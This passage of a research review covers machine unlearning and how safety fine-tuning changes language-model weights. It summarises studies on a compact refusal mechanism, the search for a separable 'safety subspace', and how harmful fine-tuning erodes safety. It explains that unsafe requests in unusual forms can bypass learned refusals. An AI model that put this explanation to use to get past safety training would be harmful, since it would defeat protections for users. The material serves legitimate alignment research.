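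To judge the results, they tested the model's knowledge of the facts it was meant to forget and the facts it was meant to keep as unlearning became stronger, using wordings the model had not seen. They divided both scores by their starting values, plotted one against the other, and calculated the area under the curve. An area of 0.5 means the model loses both kinds of fact at the same rate, while a larger area means it first loses the facts it was meant to forget.

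Unlearning was harder when the training text gave three paraphrases of each fact to be forgotten but only one wording of each retained fact, and easier when only the retained facts had paraphrases. It was more effective when every fact had three paraphrases than when every fact had one wording, so the two effects did not simply cancel out.

Wu and colleagues suggest that paraphrases lead a model to organise its knowledge in a more structured way, which gives unlearning a clearer target. An earlier version of the study, by Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), provides some evidence that paraphrases change what the model learns. The probability that Llama2-7B gave to the right answer in an unfamiliar wording rose from 0.47 after training on one wording to 0.68 after training on three, while the probability for the training wordings fell slightly, from 0.95 to 0.92. The model had learned more of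 the fact itself and relied less on one sentence. This could involve richer feature learning, but the researchers did not measure how much the features or the tangent kernel changed.

Facts that shared a passage were much harder to separate. The training texts were short biographies such as "Richard Perry, born in 1956 in Maryland, works as an airline pilot." When the researchers tried to remove one fact from a biography and keep the others, the area was close to 0.5 in nearly every case. It was generally around 0.6 or higher when each fact had its own training text.

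Unlearning worked better when the forget set contained whole biographies, so that no passage held both forgotten and retained facts, and when each fact in a biography had its own sentence. Wu and colleagues attribute the difficulty of unlearning to correlated learning. If a person's birthplace and profession always appear in the same training sentence, the gradients for the two facts are likely to overlap, so a step that lowers the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other. In the linear theory, this overlap corresponds to a large kernel entry between a forget example and a retain example.

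Pretrained knowledge may be hard to remove partly because facts in ordinary text rarely have their own sentences. An encyclopedia article, for example, mixes private details with everything else about a person. Most datasets of fictitious facts used to test unlearning keep the facts more separate. Fine-tuned facts might therefore seem easy to remove partly because researchers wrote them as separate questions and answers.

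### How safety fine-tuning changes a layer

Safety fine-tuning differs because the developer wants the added behaviour to last. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) examines how this training changes a model. The researchers trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each request combined a task with a subject. Only the combination could make a request unsafe, just as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but not with "bomb". The models first learned to follow all requests, then to give a fixed refusal to the unsafe ones. The researchers compared three safety fine-tuning methods: supervised examples, DPO, and a form of unlearning that also lowered the probability of unwanted responses.

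They concentrated on feed-forward layers near the output. Let W be one layer's weights before safety fine-tuning and ΔW the change that fine-tuning makes, so that the fine-tuned layer maps an input x to Wx + ΔWx. ΔW responded strongly to unsafe inputs and hardly at all to safe ones. Its output also lay mostly in directions that W could not produce, so later parts of the network could easily distinguish it from ordinary activity.

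Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and the second input is 1 only for unsafe requests. W copies the first input to the first output and ignores the second input, so a safe request (1, 0) and an unsafe request (1, 1) both produce (1, 0). Adding a ΔW that sends twice the second input to the second output keeps the original computation in W. The safe request still produces (1, 0), but the unsafe one now produces (1, 2). Later layers can use the second output as a signal to refuse.

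The artificial models behaved similarly. After safety fine-tuning, activity for safe and unsafe requests formed separate clusters, especially in later layers. Measured by singular values, one direction accounted for about 62% of the spread among unsafe requests and 12% among safe ones, so the safety behaviour was compact in terms of directions of activity. When the researchers increased ΔW beyond its trained size, the supervised models refused unsafe requests more reliably and still performed well on safe ones.

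This mechanism also explains a general weakness of safety fine-tuning. Some unsafe requests in unusual forms produced activity similar to that of safe requests, so the weight change from fine-tuning (ΔW) had little effect on them, and the model carried them out using abilities it had learned earlier. Safety fine-tuning had taught the model to respond differently to requests it recognised as unsafe, but had not removed those abilities.

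Jain and colleagues compared the pretrained Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B models with their chat versions and found similar clusters and weight changes. The chat versions had also learned to follow instructions, so safety training cannot account for the whole difference in weights. The artificial experiments separate the two kinds of training, but their single fixed refusal is much simpler than a real chat model's responses.

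### The search for a safety subspace

If safety behaviour had its own directions in weight space, a developer could protect those directions during later training and let everything else change. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions in five models from the Llama and Qwen families. They compared each base model's weights with those of its aligned chat version, and with those of the same base model fine-tuned only on safe responses. From each difference in weights they took the leading directions, which account for most of the change.

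They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems or on harmful responses and kept only the part of each update that lay in the leading directions. This improved mathematics after training on mathematics and increased harmfulness after training on harmful responses, in both cases more than keeping random directions did.

In another experiment, 20% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful and the rest were mathematics problems. Fine-tuning the three-billion-parameter Qwen model on this mixture raised its accuracy in mathematics from 61% to 73% and its average harmfulness score from 1.47 to 1.99, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers tried to remove the harmful part by deleting the components of the update that lay in the supposed safety directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did the gain in mathematics. Deleting these components reduced harmfulness at about the same rate as deleting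 random directions, and reduced mathematical ability more.

They also compared the main directions of different updates. For aligned models, the mathematics update and the harmful update overlapped most, although one would expect the greatest overlap between harmful fine-tuning and the reversal of safety training. The models' internal activity gave no clearer separation, because activity on two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more than activity on harmful and harmless prompts did.

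This is compatible with the mechanism that Jain and colleagues found, because a weight change can act mainly on unsafe inputs and still use directions that other updates also use. Similarly, in the task-vector experiments, a behaviour spread over all the weights could be confined to particular inputs. Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether directions were reserved for safety, while Jain and colleagues measured which inputs activated a particular change. The test by Ponkshe and colleagues matters more for whether safety behaviour survives later training, because training on only harmless examples can disturb that behaviour if it moves the weights along shared directions.

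Ponkshe and colleagues looked for linear subspaces, mainly among the largest components of each update, so despite their negative result, safety behaviour could still depend on a small component or on a nonlinear combination of features. Their results still count against the simple version of the hypothesis, in which a compact safety mechanism is separate from the rest of the model and a developer can protect it by itself.

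### Safety training and data filtering in pretraining

Maini and colleagues (2025) and Sam and colleagues (2025) reported that unsafe behaviour learned in pretraining is harder to remove through later training. This fits the mechanism in which safety fine-tuning adds a response and leaves earlier abilities in place. It also suggests that safe behaviour may last longer if developers teach it during pretraining.

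Filtering the pretraining data is more thorough than unlearning after training, because the model never learns the unwanted material. In the experiments on removable modules, control models trained on filtered data learned a missing subject more slowly than models that had unlearned it after training.

A model trained on filtered data lacks some knowledge but has not learned to refuse, and it can still learn the subject from new data, whereas a model with safety training may refuse reliably and still have the knowledge. The success of filtering shows the advantage of leaving no old structure to reconnect, but not whether structures built in the rich regime are more durable than those built in the lazy regime.

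Learning something early does not always make it harder to suppress. When Yu and colleagues varied the order of training, refusals were easier to suppress if the model had learned them earlier. Their experiment used only fine-tuning datasets, so the result does not contradict the evidence on pretraining. But it suggests that order alone does not explain why what a model learns in pretraining is harder to suppress. The amount of training, or the way the pretraining material is connected, may be part of the reason.

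### Explanations other than regime

Repetition is an alternative explanation, since a well-known fact may appear thousands of times in pretraining but an invented one only a few times in fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues found that training on more texts about the facts to be forgotten made those facts harder to remove. They attribute this partly to frequency, because three paraphrases also mean three training texts. Repeating one sentence three times would separate the effect of frequency from the effect of varied wording. Frequency alone cannot easily explain why paraphrasing the whole dataset helped removal, since the facts to be forgotten then appeared more often too.

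The size of the weight change could also matter. A small fine-tuning update may be easy to reverse, while pretraining moves the weights much further from their random starting point. The film-review results of Rahimi Afzal and colleagues suggest a way to separate the effect of distance from that of regime. Models trained with λ = 0 and λ = 1 reached similar accuracy and were about equally far from linear, although one had moved almost five times as far as the other. If researchers taught models facts using these two settings and then tried to remove the facts, a difference in the results would suggest that distance matters. They could use larger values of λ to vary how close training is to linear, but would have to account for the smaller distances. No study described here has done this for facts or refusals.

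Chew and colleagues compare pretrained with fine-tuned knowledge, but their comparison does not separate these explanations. Real landmarks differ from fictitious ones in how often they appeared in training, how many ways they were described, and how much related information the model learned. In the study by Li and colleagues, the subject matter differs too. Both studies show that tests on newly added facts can make unlearning look more effective than it is, but neither shows that rich pretraining is the reason.

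The evidence is clearest for entanglement. In the biography experiments, Wu and colleagues started from the same fine-tuned model and used either whole biographies or single facts from many biographies as the forget set. Whole biographies were easier to remove, and the training regime cannot explain the difference because the model's training history was the same in both cases. The regime might still influence how strongly a model links facts that share a passage. Researchers could test this by training lazy and rich models on the same biographies and comparing how much the facts' gradients overlap in each.
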